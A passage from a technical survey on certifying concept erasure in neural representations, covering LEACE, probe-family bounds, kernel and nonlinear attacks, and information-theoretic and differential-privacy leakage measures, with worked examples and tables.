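z = v − W⁺PW(v − E[v]).

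Here v is the original vector. W whitens the vectors, removing correlations and giving every direction the same variance, and W⁺ reverses this. P projects onto the whitened directions in which the class means differ.

With two classes, we can rotate the coordinates so that the class means differ only in the first one. The LEACE formula then replaces that coordinate with its best linear prediction from the others. Setting it to a constant would also guard the concept, but would usually change the vectors more.

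On BERT vectors of the biographies, LEACE reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting gender. Occupation accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### From the sample to the population

LEACE makes the class means equal in the sample used to fit it, so a linear probe trained and tested on that sample must score at chance. That score gives no evidence about how well the erasure works on new people. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They erased attributes such as wearing earrings from the vectors of four image models. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting sample and averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new people.

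Estimation error explains a gap of this size. He and colleagues estimate that, with n examples in d dimensions and a share p of people who have the attribute, the best linear score could reach an AUROC of roughly

Φ( √( (d − 1)/(2n·p(1 − p)) ) ).

For 768 dimensions and a balanced attribute, this is 0.65 with 10,000 examples and 0.55 with 100,000. It is a rough upper bound because an attacker also has to estimate the right direction.

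A certificate needs a bound with a stated probability, and limiting the size of the probe's weights makes one possible. Suppose the concept is balanced, every original vector has length at most R, and the probe's weight vector has length at most B, with any intercept. Let Δ be the difference between the two population means after erasure. By Jensen's inequality, the probe's cross-entropy is at least

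log( 1 + e^(−w·Δ/2) ) ≥ log 2 − w·Δ/4,

where w is the weight vector. Therefore

I_V(Z→Y) ≤ B·|Δ|/4.

If the sample means match exactly, Δ consists entirely of sampling error. With n/2 vectors from each class, the expected error in the difference between the original means is at most 2R/√n. McDiarmid's inequality adds 4.9R/√n for 95% confidence. The eraser is a linear map, so it can lengthen this error by at most a factor s, which the certifier can compute from its matrix. The result is

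I_V(Z→Y) ≤ 1.7·s·BR/√n.

The factor s is 1 for an orthogonal projection and can be larger for LEACE. The certifier can reuse the fitting sample here because the error bound concerns the original vectors and holds for any eraser fitted to that sample.

| BR | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 nats | 0.005 nats | 0.002 nats |
| 10 | 0.17 nats | 0.055 nats | 0.017 nats |
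| 28 | 0.48 nats | 0.15 nats | 0.048 nats |

The table uses s = 1. BR is the most the vector can add to the probe's logit. With no intercept, a probe with BR = 1 can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%, while BR = 10 allows near certainty.

The dimension affects R, although it doesn't appear in the formula. A whitened vector of 768 numbers has a typical length of about 28, so the bottom row is roughly what a weight limit of B = 1 gives for such vectors. The effect of the limit also depends on the vectors' scale, because a recipient who multiplies every vector by ten and keeps the same weight limit is in effect using probes with a B ten times as large.

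For other families, Xu and colleagues prove that V-information in the sample differs from its population value by at most

4·ℜₙ + 2C·√( 2·log(1/δ)/n )

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. C limits the size of any log-probability the probes assign. ℜₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit n random coin tosses. For linear probes without an intercept it is at most BR/√n, because n vectors with random signs add up to a typical length of at most R√n. With BR = 10 and a million examples, the theorem gives a margin of 0.094 nats, more than five times the 0.017 in the table. It is looser but far more general.

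### Finding the best probe in the family

To use this theorem, the certifier needs the V-information in the sample, which requires finding the best probe in the family. Any worse probe gives a value that is too low. For linear probes trained on cross-entropy, the loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global one, and the certifier can check how close training came to the minimum loss. If the intercept is optimal and the gradient with respect to the weights has length g, no other permitted weights can lower the loss by more than 2Bg. With B = 10 and g = 0.0001, that is 0.002 nats.

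No such check exists for neural networks, since a small gradient may only mean training has stalled. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, new classifiers recovered attributes that an adversary with the same architecture had missed. For this reason, Jovanović and colleagues object to fairness bounds that rely on a trained two-layer network.

Large networks can also overestimate the information that remains. If a network can memorise 10,000 random labels, its estimate on the sample will be 0.693 nats even after perfect erasure. Its Rademacher complexity is also large, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the population.

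### Kernel probes

Kernel probes can be nonlinear, but training them is still a convex problem. A kernel k(z, z′) measures how similar two vectors are, and the probe's logit is a weighted sum of similarities to reference vectors. Such a probe is the same as a linear probe on a feature vector φ(z), which may be infinitely long, with φ(z)·φ(z′) = k(z, z′).

The bound for linear probes therefore carries over, with |Δ| now the distance between the classes' mean feature vectors. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−|z − z′|²/(2h²)), every feature vector has length 1, so R = 1 in any number of dimensions. If D is the distance measured on n fresh vectors, then with 95% confidence

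I_V(Z→Y) ≤ B·(D + 6.9/√n)/4.

With a Gaussian kernel, the classes have the same mean feature vector only if their distributions are identical. This does not provide the distribution-free certificate that the lookup argument rules out, because the probe's weights are limited by B. If the alternating strips from the noise example are made h/100 wide, moving a vector to the next strip changes its feature vector by at most 0.01, so the class means are at most 0.01 apart. A probe with B = 1 can then extract at most 0.0025 nats, even though Z determines the concept. To recover the concept from the strips, a probe's answer must change sharply over tiny distances, which requires a very large weight vector.

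Akbari et al. and Simai et al. both train their erasers to minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For two classes, HSIC is proportional to the squared distance between their mean feature vectors. Either team could therefore obtain a certificate for kernel probes by computing HSIC on fresh data. With about 98,000 test biographies and balanced classes, the margin would be 0.0055·B nats.

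Earlier kernel erasers, such as kSAL, map the vectors into a feature space and erase the concept linearly there. Akbari and colleagues point out that this protects only against linear probes in that space, so a probe that is nonlinear in the same features may still recover the concept. Belrose and colleagues note that erasers fitted with one kernel do not generalise well to others.

### Attacks from outside the family

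After LEACE was applied to the CelebA vectors, linear probes averaged at most 0.554, but a network with two hidden layers averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. Training against nonlinear probes may not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues trained fair representations against one family of neural networks and attacked them with others, on Adult, German and Heritage Health. The representations mostly withstood the family used in training but leaked more to the others.

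Recent nonlinear erasers better resist probes outside their training objective. Simai and colleagues compared their method with Akbari and colleagues' Obliviator on four language models' vectors of the biographies. The table gives occupation accuracy at about the same gender accuracy. The range for Obliviator covers versions trained with and without occupation labels.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
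|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Always guessing the larger class gives about 53.5% for gender, so the LLaMA vectors still leak noticeably at this setting. The other gender scores are close to chance, but all probe scores are only lower bounds.

The sample used for erasure also matters. Akbari and colleagues skewed a set of tweets so that 80% of the happy ones came from one racial group and 80% of the sad ones from the other. As the skew increased, erasing race reduced the accuracy of sentiment predictions more.

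### What else the recipient knows

A certificate must also state what input the probe receives. He and colleagues consider a hospital that releases vectors of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The concept is whether the image shows a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Of 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also show pneumothorax, so someone who knows only the diagnosis can predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

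After LEACE, an attacker who had only the vectors scored 0.804. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker scored 0.771, when vectors that added nothing to the diagnosis would have given 0.5. Even logistic regression scored 0.606. The vectors therefore still reveal something beyond the diagnosis, which an auditor might miss because 0.804 is below 0.886.

Part of this leak is unavoidable with LEACE. A linear score that depends on the diagnosis but is otherwise unrelated to the tube has a higher average among patients with a tube, because more of them have pneumothorax. Linear guardedness requires the average to be the same with and without a tube. So if the task and the concept are associated, vectors that keep a linear signal for the task cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each diagnosis.

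He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, which equalises the means within each diagnosis instead. Linear classifiers detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.907 from the original vectors, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. When the team fitted the erasers on the vectors to be released, a logistic attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. A neural network still reached 0.655. TC-LEACE deliberately leaves the overall association in place, so it suits only a hospital willing to reveal whatever the diagnosis implies.

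In the biographies, the typical gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their true occupation was 0.198 before erasure. LEACE reduced it to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the erased vectors. The gap is measured within each occupation, where overall guardedness does not equalise the vectors of men and women.

### A classifier on top of a classifier

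*Log-linear Guardedness and Its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2023) studies the case where the recipient sees only the output of a classifier that reads the representation. Log-linear classifiers are logistic regression and its multiclass version, which turns one linear score per class into probabilities.

Suppose no linear rule with a yes-or-no answer can predict a balanced concept with accuracy above a. Then someone who sees only the decision of a binary logistic regression classifier cannot exceed that accuracy either. The decision is itself such a rule, and they can only copy it, reverse it or ignore it.

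Equal means do not guarantee this condition. In the XOR example, the rule "yes unless both signs are −1" is linear, and it outputs yes for all of one class and half of the other, a gap of 50 percentage points. The condition is also demanding, because if every linear rule scored exactly 50% on a balanced concept, the two classes would have identical distributions by the Cramér–Wold theorem. The mutual information would then be zero.

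A multiclass classifier's output can reveal a concept that is linearly guarded. In the XOR example, a log-linear classifier can perfectly identify which of the four pairs of signs occurred, because each pair has a linear score that is highest for that pair. A second classifier can read the pair from this output and multiply the signs, which recovers all 0.693 nats. Belrose and colleagues warn in a footnote that a classifier stacked on the probabilities of a multiclass one can recover the erased concept. A 28-way occupation classifier could reveal gender in the same way.

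### The dispute over computational limits

Xu and colleagues argue that information should depend on what an observer can compute, which is a reason to certify erasure against a given family of probes. For example, an encrypted message with a known public key holds as much Shannon information as the plain text, but nobody without the private key can use it. A certificate based on I(Y;Z) would reject the release of this message, although releasing it is safe in practice.

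Removing all Shannon information may also be infeasible. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, nobody can efficiently protect a concept from every nonlinear adversary without destroying the vectors. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, the vectors contain the concept in encrypted form, and erasing it would require breaking the encryption.

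Jovanović and colleagues, by contrast, require a certificate to cover every classifier, because an organisation that releases data cannot choose its customers' models. They call certificates limited to kernel models unrealistic.

For public releases, the second position is stronger. The argument from encryption justifies ignoring attacks that would take too much computation to run, but linear and kernel probes are a tiny fraction of the attacks people can run. In He and colleagues' CelebA experiments, fitting an eraser and then training and testing every probe and attacker took 50 seconds on average on a single graphics processor. Cryptographers also limit their adversaries, but only to feasible computation, and they rely on specific problems that they have reason to believe are hard. There is no similar reason to believe that recovering a concept from a network's activations is hard.

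A family certificate is appropriate when the organisation controls which models read the erased vectors. Suppose a company's own software feeds the vectors to a logistic regression model with a fixed weight limit, and nobody else sees them. The linear bound then covers every model the company might train this way. If the model is already fixed, the company can instead use fresh data to measure what the model's outputs reveal about the concept.

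In an intermediate case, later layers of the same network use the erased vectors. The organisation knows exactly what these layers compute, but they are not linear. Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the eraser for the first layer, pass the erased vectors through that layer, fit the next eraser on the result, and so on. The order matters because each erasure changes the vectors that later layers receive.

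They used this to test how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For LLaMA 7B, scrubbing raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions instead left it at 0.69. SAL, an earlier linear eraser, evidently destroyed much other information as well, because it raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone.

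These results show that the model depends on linearly readable parts of speech, but scrubbing may not hide them completely, because each layer also contains nonlinear steps that could compute a product like the one in XOR. A frozen network at least never learned to use whatever nonlinear form of the concept survives erasure. It could learn to if training continued with the erasers in place, and Belrose and colleagues leave open whether training would get around the erasers by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

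## Other measures of leakage from information theory and privacy

Mutual information averages leakage over people, so it can be small even when the concept leaks completely for a few of them. Suppose a company releases the true gender of one person in 1,000, chosen at random, and a blank for everyone else. If gender is balanced, this leaks 0.001 × 0.693, or about 0.0007 nats, and the best probe is right 50.05% of the time. In a release that covers a million people, about 1,000 would have their gender revealed, even though both numbers are close to their values under perfect erasure.

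Researchers in information theory and computer security have proposed other measures, most of which start from what an attacker is trying to do.

### Maximal leakage

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, measure how much a release helps someone guess. The attacker sees Z and wants to guess some property U that depends on the concept Y, possibly with added randomness. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Z can raise the probability of a correct guess, over every possible U. It has a simple formula:

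L(Y→Z) = log Σ_z max_y p(z|y),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous representations. For two classes, the larger of the two densities integrates to 1 + TV, so L = log(1 + TV). That is 0.52 nats in the Gaussian example and 0.693 in the XOR example.

Allowing U to be random matters when the classes are unequal. In the earlier case, a third of the people are women and Z is a bit that equals 1 for 60% of women and 40% of men. The best guess of someone's gender is "man" whatever the bit is, so the bit doesn't improve the guess. But if we split the men at random into two equal groups and ask the attacker which of the three groups a person belongs to, the attacker is right a third of the time without the bit and 40% of the time with it. That is an improvement by a factor of 1.2, which is exactly 1 + TV.

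The formula doesn't contain the class proportions, so a given limit on L protects a rare group as well as a common one. Issa and colleagues also prove that L stays the same if the attacker gets several guesses, picks U after seeing Z, or values some correct guesses more than others.

An example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith has been used to argue that mutual information can rank leaks in the wrong order. One program reveals a random 128-bit key in full one time in eight and otherwise reveals almost nothing. Another always reveals the first 17 bits. Mutual information is 16.2 bits for the first program and 17 for the second, so by this measure the second leaks slightly more. But an attacker with one guess at the whole key succeeds more than an eighth of the time with the first program, and has a chance of about 1 in 2¹¹¹ with the second. Maximal leakage is 125 bits for the first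 program and 17 for the second, so it ranks the first as the worse leak.

This example depends on a secret with a huge number of values. For a balanced binary concept, small mutual information implies small maximal leakage, because TV ≤ √(2·I(Y;Z)). If the mutual information is certified to be at most 0.01 nats, then L is at most about 0.13 nats.

Maximal leakage can also be small when a few people are fully exposed, because it too averages over outputs. For the company that reveals one person in 1,000, it is log 1.001, or 0.0010 nats. Issa and colleagues explicitly assume a designer who tolerates very revealing outputs if they are rare enough. For binary concepts, maximal leakage is in one way less informative than mutual information, because it depends only on TV. Revealing the class of 14% of people and giving everyone a label that is right 57% of the time have the same TV and therefore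 the same maximal leakage, 0.13 nats, but their mutual information differs tenfold.

### The leakage of a single output

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, compute the leakage of each output separately:

ℓ(Y→z) = log max_y p(y|z)/p(y).

The pointwise leakage ℓ(z) is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing z raises the probability of any class. It is zero for a blank output and log(1/0.5), or 0.693 nats, for an output that reveals one person's class, which is the most a balanced binary concept allows. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the average of e^ℓ. The exposed person barely affects this average, which is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 2 = 1.001.

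Saeidian and colleagues define two main guarantees. Under ε-PML, every output has a pointwise leakage of at most ε. Under (ε,δ)-PML, outputs with a total probability of at most δ may have leakage above ε. The one-in-1,000 release satisfies (0, 0.001)-PML but fails ε-PML for every ε below 0.693. The Gaussian example also fails ε-PML for every ε below 0.693, because a z far from zero almost determines the class. About 17% of people in that example get a z that identifies their class with more than 98% confidence.

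A certified upper bound on mutual information implies an (ε,δ)-type guarantee. For a balanced binary concept, I(Y;Z) is the average of log 2 − h(a), where h is the binary entropy and a is the probability of the likelier class given Z. By Markov's inequality, an observer can name the class with at least 90% confidence for at most a fraction I(Y;Z)/0.368 of people. A bound of 0.01 nats limits this share to 2.7%.

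Unlike the other measures here, the (ε,δ) guarantee can fail after post-processing. Revealing the class of 14% of people and leaving the rest blank satisfies (0, 0.14)-PML. If the recipient replaces every blank with a coin toss, each person's label is right 57% of the time, and every output leaks 0.13 nats. The coin tosses add no information, but they spread the leak over every output, so the guarantee no longer holds. Saeidian and colleagues fix this with a variant called event maximal leakage, which limits the leakage of every *set* of outputs with a total probability of at least δ.

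### Local differential privacy

Local differential privacy also considers every output, and it doesn't use the class proportions. It requires

p(z|y) ≤ e^ε · p(z|y′)

for every output z and every pair of classes y and y′. The standard way to achieve it is randomised response, an old technique for surveys on sensitive topics. For a binary concept, it releases the true class with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the other class the rest of the time. At ε = 0.5 the released class is right 62.2% of the time and leaks 0.030 nats of mutual information. For a balanced concept, no other release with the same ε can leak more or give a probe higher accuracy. To guarantee at most 0.01 nats in this way, ε has to be about 0.28.

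The Gaussian example satisfies no finite ε, because the ratio of its two class densities at z is e^(2z), which grows without limit. Moving the means closer together doesn't help, since the ratio is unbounded whenever they differ. Laplace noise has heavier tails, which keep the ratio bounded. Adding it with scale 4 to a concept coded as +1 and −1 gives ε = 0.5.

Saeidian and colleagues consider this standard too pessimistic. In their example, a secret has n equally common values and Z has n possible outputs, all equally likely except that the first value never produces the first output. With n = 1,000, the first output rules out only one of the 1,000 values, and no output has a pointwise leakage above about 0.001 nats. But the single zero probability makes ε infinite, as it would be if Z revealed the secret completely.

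The objection matters little for a balanced binary concept, where ruling out one class reveals the other. For such a concept, the two standards are equivalent when ε is below 0.693 nats, because ε-PML then implies local differential privacy with parameter log( e^ε/(2 − e^ε) ).

Organisations sometimes choose values of ε that guarantee very little privacy. Saeidian and colleagues cite a study of Apple's deployment of local differential privacy, which found a small ε for each piece of data but a total of up to 16 per day. At ε = 16, an observer's certainty could rise from 50% to 99.99999%.

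### Which guarantees imply which

The measures form a chain:

I(Y;Z) ≤ E[ℓ(Y→Z)] ≤ L(Y→Z) ≤ max_z ℓ(Y→z) ≤ ε of local differential privacy.

A limit on any quantity in the chain also limits everything to its left, but limiting the quantities to its right is harder. Issa and colleagues prove that no constant multiple of mutual information bounds maximal leakage. For a label that is right 51% of the time, maximal leakage is 99 times the mutual information, and this ratio grows without limit as the label's accuracy approaches 50%. A small average leakage also puts no useful limit on the leakage from the worst output, as the one-in-1,000 release shows.

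Maximal α-leakage fills the space between mutual information, at α = 1, and maximal leakage, as α goes to infinity. For the cases below, in which the classes are balanced and symmetric, it equals

α/(α − 1) · log Σ_z ( ½ Σ_y p(z|y)^α )^(1/α).

A larger α gives more weight to outputs that strongly favour one class. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) interprets the measure through guesswork, the number of guesses an attacker needs to find the secret.

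| Release, in nats | Mutual information | α-leakage, α = 2 | Maximal leakage | Largest pointwise leakage | Local differential privacy, ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class revealed for 1 person in 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | 0.693 | infinite |
| Label that is right 57% of the time | 0.0098 | 0.019 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.28 |
| Class revealed for 14% of people | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.131 | 0.693 | infinite |
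| Randomised response, ε = 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.058 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian example | 0.337 | 0.426 | 0.521 | 0.693 | infinite |
| XOR example | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | infinite |

The measures in the two rightmost columns score the release about one person in 1,000 as no better than XOR, which reveals everyone. Whether that is reasonable depends on the harm. A company that wants to keep gender out of its hiring decisions cares mostly about averages, which TV and mutual information measure. If the concept is a medical diagnosis, revealing even one person's diagnosis with certainty may be unacceptable, however rarely it happens.

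Issa and colleagues prove that the maximal leakage of two releases is at most the sum of their individual leakages if the releases are independent *given the secret*. The two signs in the XOR example don't meet this condition, so using maximal leakage doesn't remove the need to certify releases jointly.

### Protecting the whole input

Privacy researchers usually treat the whole input X as the secret. Under local differential privacy for X, the densities p(z|x) and p(z|x′) differ by a factor of at most e^ε for every pair of inputs. If Z is generated from X alone, the density of Z for a class is an average of p(z|x) over the inputs in that class, so the same bound holds for any two classes of the concept. By the data-processing inequality, a bound on maximal leakage about X also bounds maximal leakage about the concept, and a similar result holds for pointwise leakage.

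This kind of certificate is attractive because it needs no labels or samples and covers concepts that nobody has thought of yet. But it also limits how much Z can reveal about everything the recipient wants to know. At ε = 0.5, no classifier can predict any balanced yes-or-no property of the input with more than 62.2% accuracy, and Z can hold at most 0.12 nats about the input. By contrast, perfectly erasing only gender from the list of 400,000 biographies could in principle keep 12.2 nats.

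The earlier representation that reveals only a person's occupation also fails. Its maximal leakage about the whole input is 3.33 nats, and it satisfies no finite ε.

Adding noise to activations looks particularly ineffective when measured by maximal leakage about the whole input. Issa and colleagues show that if the input can be any real number, the maximal leakage is infinite no matter how much independent noise is added. Clipping makes the leakage finite, but it is still about √d·R/σ for vectors that fill a d-dimensional ball of radius R when d is large. With 768 dimensions and σ = 7.1R, the mutual information about the whole input is at most 0.01 nats, while the maximal leakage is about 3.9 nats.

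The two numbers are compatible because maximal leakage covers guesses about very specific properties. The noisy vector might raise an attacker's chance of naming one exact input from one in a billion to 49 in a billion. For a balanced concept, the same noise limits maximal leakage to 0.11 nats. Quantisation compares better by this measure, since a deterministic encoder with k outputs has a maximal leakage of exactly log k. An encoder with 100 cells is far more useful than the noisy vector, and its maximal leakage of 4.6 nats is not much higher.

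Ordinary differential privacy protects something else again, namely one person's record in a database from which someone computes a statistic or trains a model. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, restate it in terms of mutual information. Let X₁, …, X_n be the records and let Z now be the published result. Their condition is

I(X_i; Z | all the other records) ≤ ε

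for every record i and every distribution of the database. They prove that ε-differential privacy implies this condition with limit min(ε, ε²). The condition in turn implies the common relaxed form of differential privacy, (ε,δ), which allows a small additive error δ in the probabilities.

*Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) shows that differential privacy limits mutual information, but that limiting mutual information does not guarantee differential privacy, because a revealing response to a very rare input hardly affects mutual information. This counterexample no longer works if one uses the largest mutual information over all input distributions, which is what Cuff and Yu's condition measures for a single record. Their condition still averages over outputs, though, so the one-in-1,000 release scores 0.0007 nats on it.

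Conditioning on the other records assumes an attacker who already knows everyone else's data. Cuff and Yu warn that an attacker who knows less may learn more from the result when records are correlated, as those of friends in a social network often are. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) studies this problem using pointwise leakage. A simpler problem for erasure is that an encoder trained with strong differential privacy reveals almost nothing about any individual in the training set but may still encode each new person's gender in their vector.

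### The estimation problem remains

Switching to a different measure doesn't help a certifier who has only samples of a continuous representation. The lookup proof applies to every measure in the table, because each is zero under perfect erasure and reaches its maximum when Z determines Y.

Issa and colleagues study how many samples it takes to estimate maximal leakage when both variables have finitely many values. No number of samples is enough in general, because an extremely rare value of the secret counts as much as a common one. If the certifier knows that every value of the secret has a probability of at least θ, the number of samples needed is roughly proportional to the number of possible outputs divided by θ.

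Most of those samples are needed to avoid *overestimating* the leakage. For a balanced binary concept, their formula requires about 19,000 samples to be 95% sure of not underestimating it by more than 0.1 nats, however many outputs there are. This guarantee doesn't get around the impossibility result. When no vector appears twice, an estimate based on counting frequencies never underestimates the leakage, but only because it is always 0.693 nats, whether or not erasure worked.

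*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) estimates the leakage of systems whose inner workings are unknown. It uses nearest-neighbour classifiers to estimate the Bayes error, then converts this into min-entropy leakage, the logarithm of the factor by which seeing the output raises the probability that the best guess of the secret is correct. For a balanced concept, min-entropy leakage equals maximal leakage.

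A nearest-neighbour rule predicts the secret from the most similar outputs in its training data, so it can handle outputs it has never seen. On one simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, it came within 5% of the true error after 333 examples, while counting frequencies took 35,016. But Cherubin and colleagues built another system, with two secrets, in which neighbouring outputs always belong to different secrets, the same pattern of alternating strips that a lookup argument uses. Counting needed 22,908 examples on this system and the nearest-neighbour rule needed 29,863. A version that uses more neighbours needed 62,325, and for a while it did worse than guessing.

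They connect these results to the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all learning rules do equally well on unseen outputs when averaged over every possible distribution, so no estimator can guarantee its accuracy at a given sample size. They recommend running several estimators and keeping the one that converges fastest. They also note that for continuous outputs, no method can provide confidence intervals without stronger assumptions.

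In their experiments with continuous outputs, the estimates of leakage were too low. They added Laplace noise at three levels to the locations of people who had checked in around San Francisco on Gowalla, a former social network. At the highest noise level, the true leakage was 1.99 bits and the estimate was 1.80. At the other two levels, the estimates were too low by 0.08 and 0.03 bits. Apart from sampling error, this kind of estimate is a lower bound, like the estimate from any other probe.

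### What a designer can guarantee

The designer of a channel can limit the leakage from every output, including the worst. *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) looks for the most useful channel that satisfies such a limit. Saeidian and colleagues compared an optimised channel of this kind with randomised response for a secret with three values. At the same pointwise leakage, the optimised channel kept more mutual information about the secret for all three sets of class proportions they tried. Designing it requires knowing those proportions, whereas randomised response doesn't. *Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (2024) describes how pointwise leakage extends to secrets with infinitely many values.

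These channels take the secret as their input, but the designer of an eraser controls only p(z|x). The design alone therefore gives a guarantee for the whole input x. A less demanding guarantee that covers only one concept also requires data about how the classes differ.

Finite representations allow this, and the earlier certificates for learned encoders convert directly to limits on maximal leakage. For FARE's representation of Californian census records, the limit of 0.028 on TV becomes 0.028 nats, and for the Health records, the limit of 0.391 becomes 0.33 nats. Within either limit, the representation could still reveal a few people's class with certainty.

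The intervals for individual cells are stronger, because they hold for all cells at once. In the ten-cell example, the larger group makes up at most 64.4% of any cell and at least 48.6% of the population. The pointwise leakage of every cell is therefore at most log(0.644/0.486), or 0.28 nats, and no one can infer a person's gender from their representation with more than 64.4% confidence.

This works only if every possible output appears often in the sample. If an output occurs for one person in 100,000 and reveals their class, a sample of 10,000 people will miss it about 90% of the time. A designer can prevent this by merging rare outputs before drawing the data for the certificate. Merging loses some detail about unusual people, but the certifier will have counted every remaining output.
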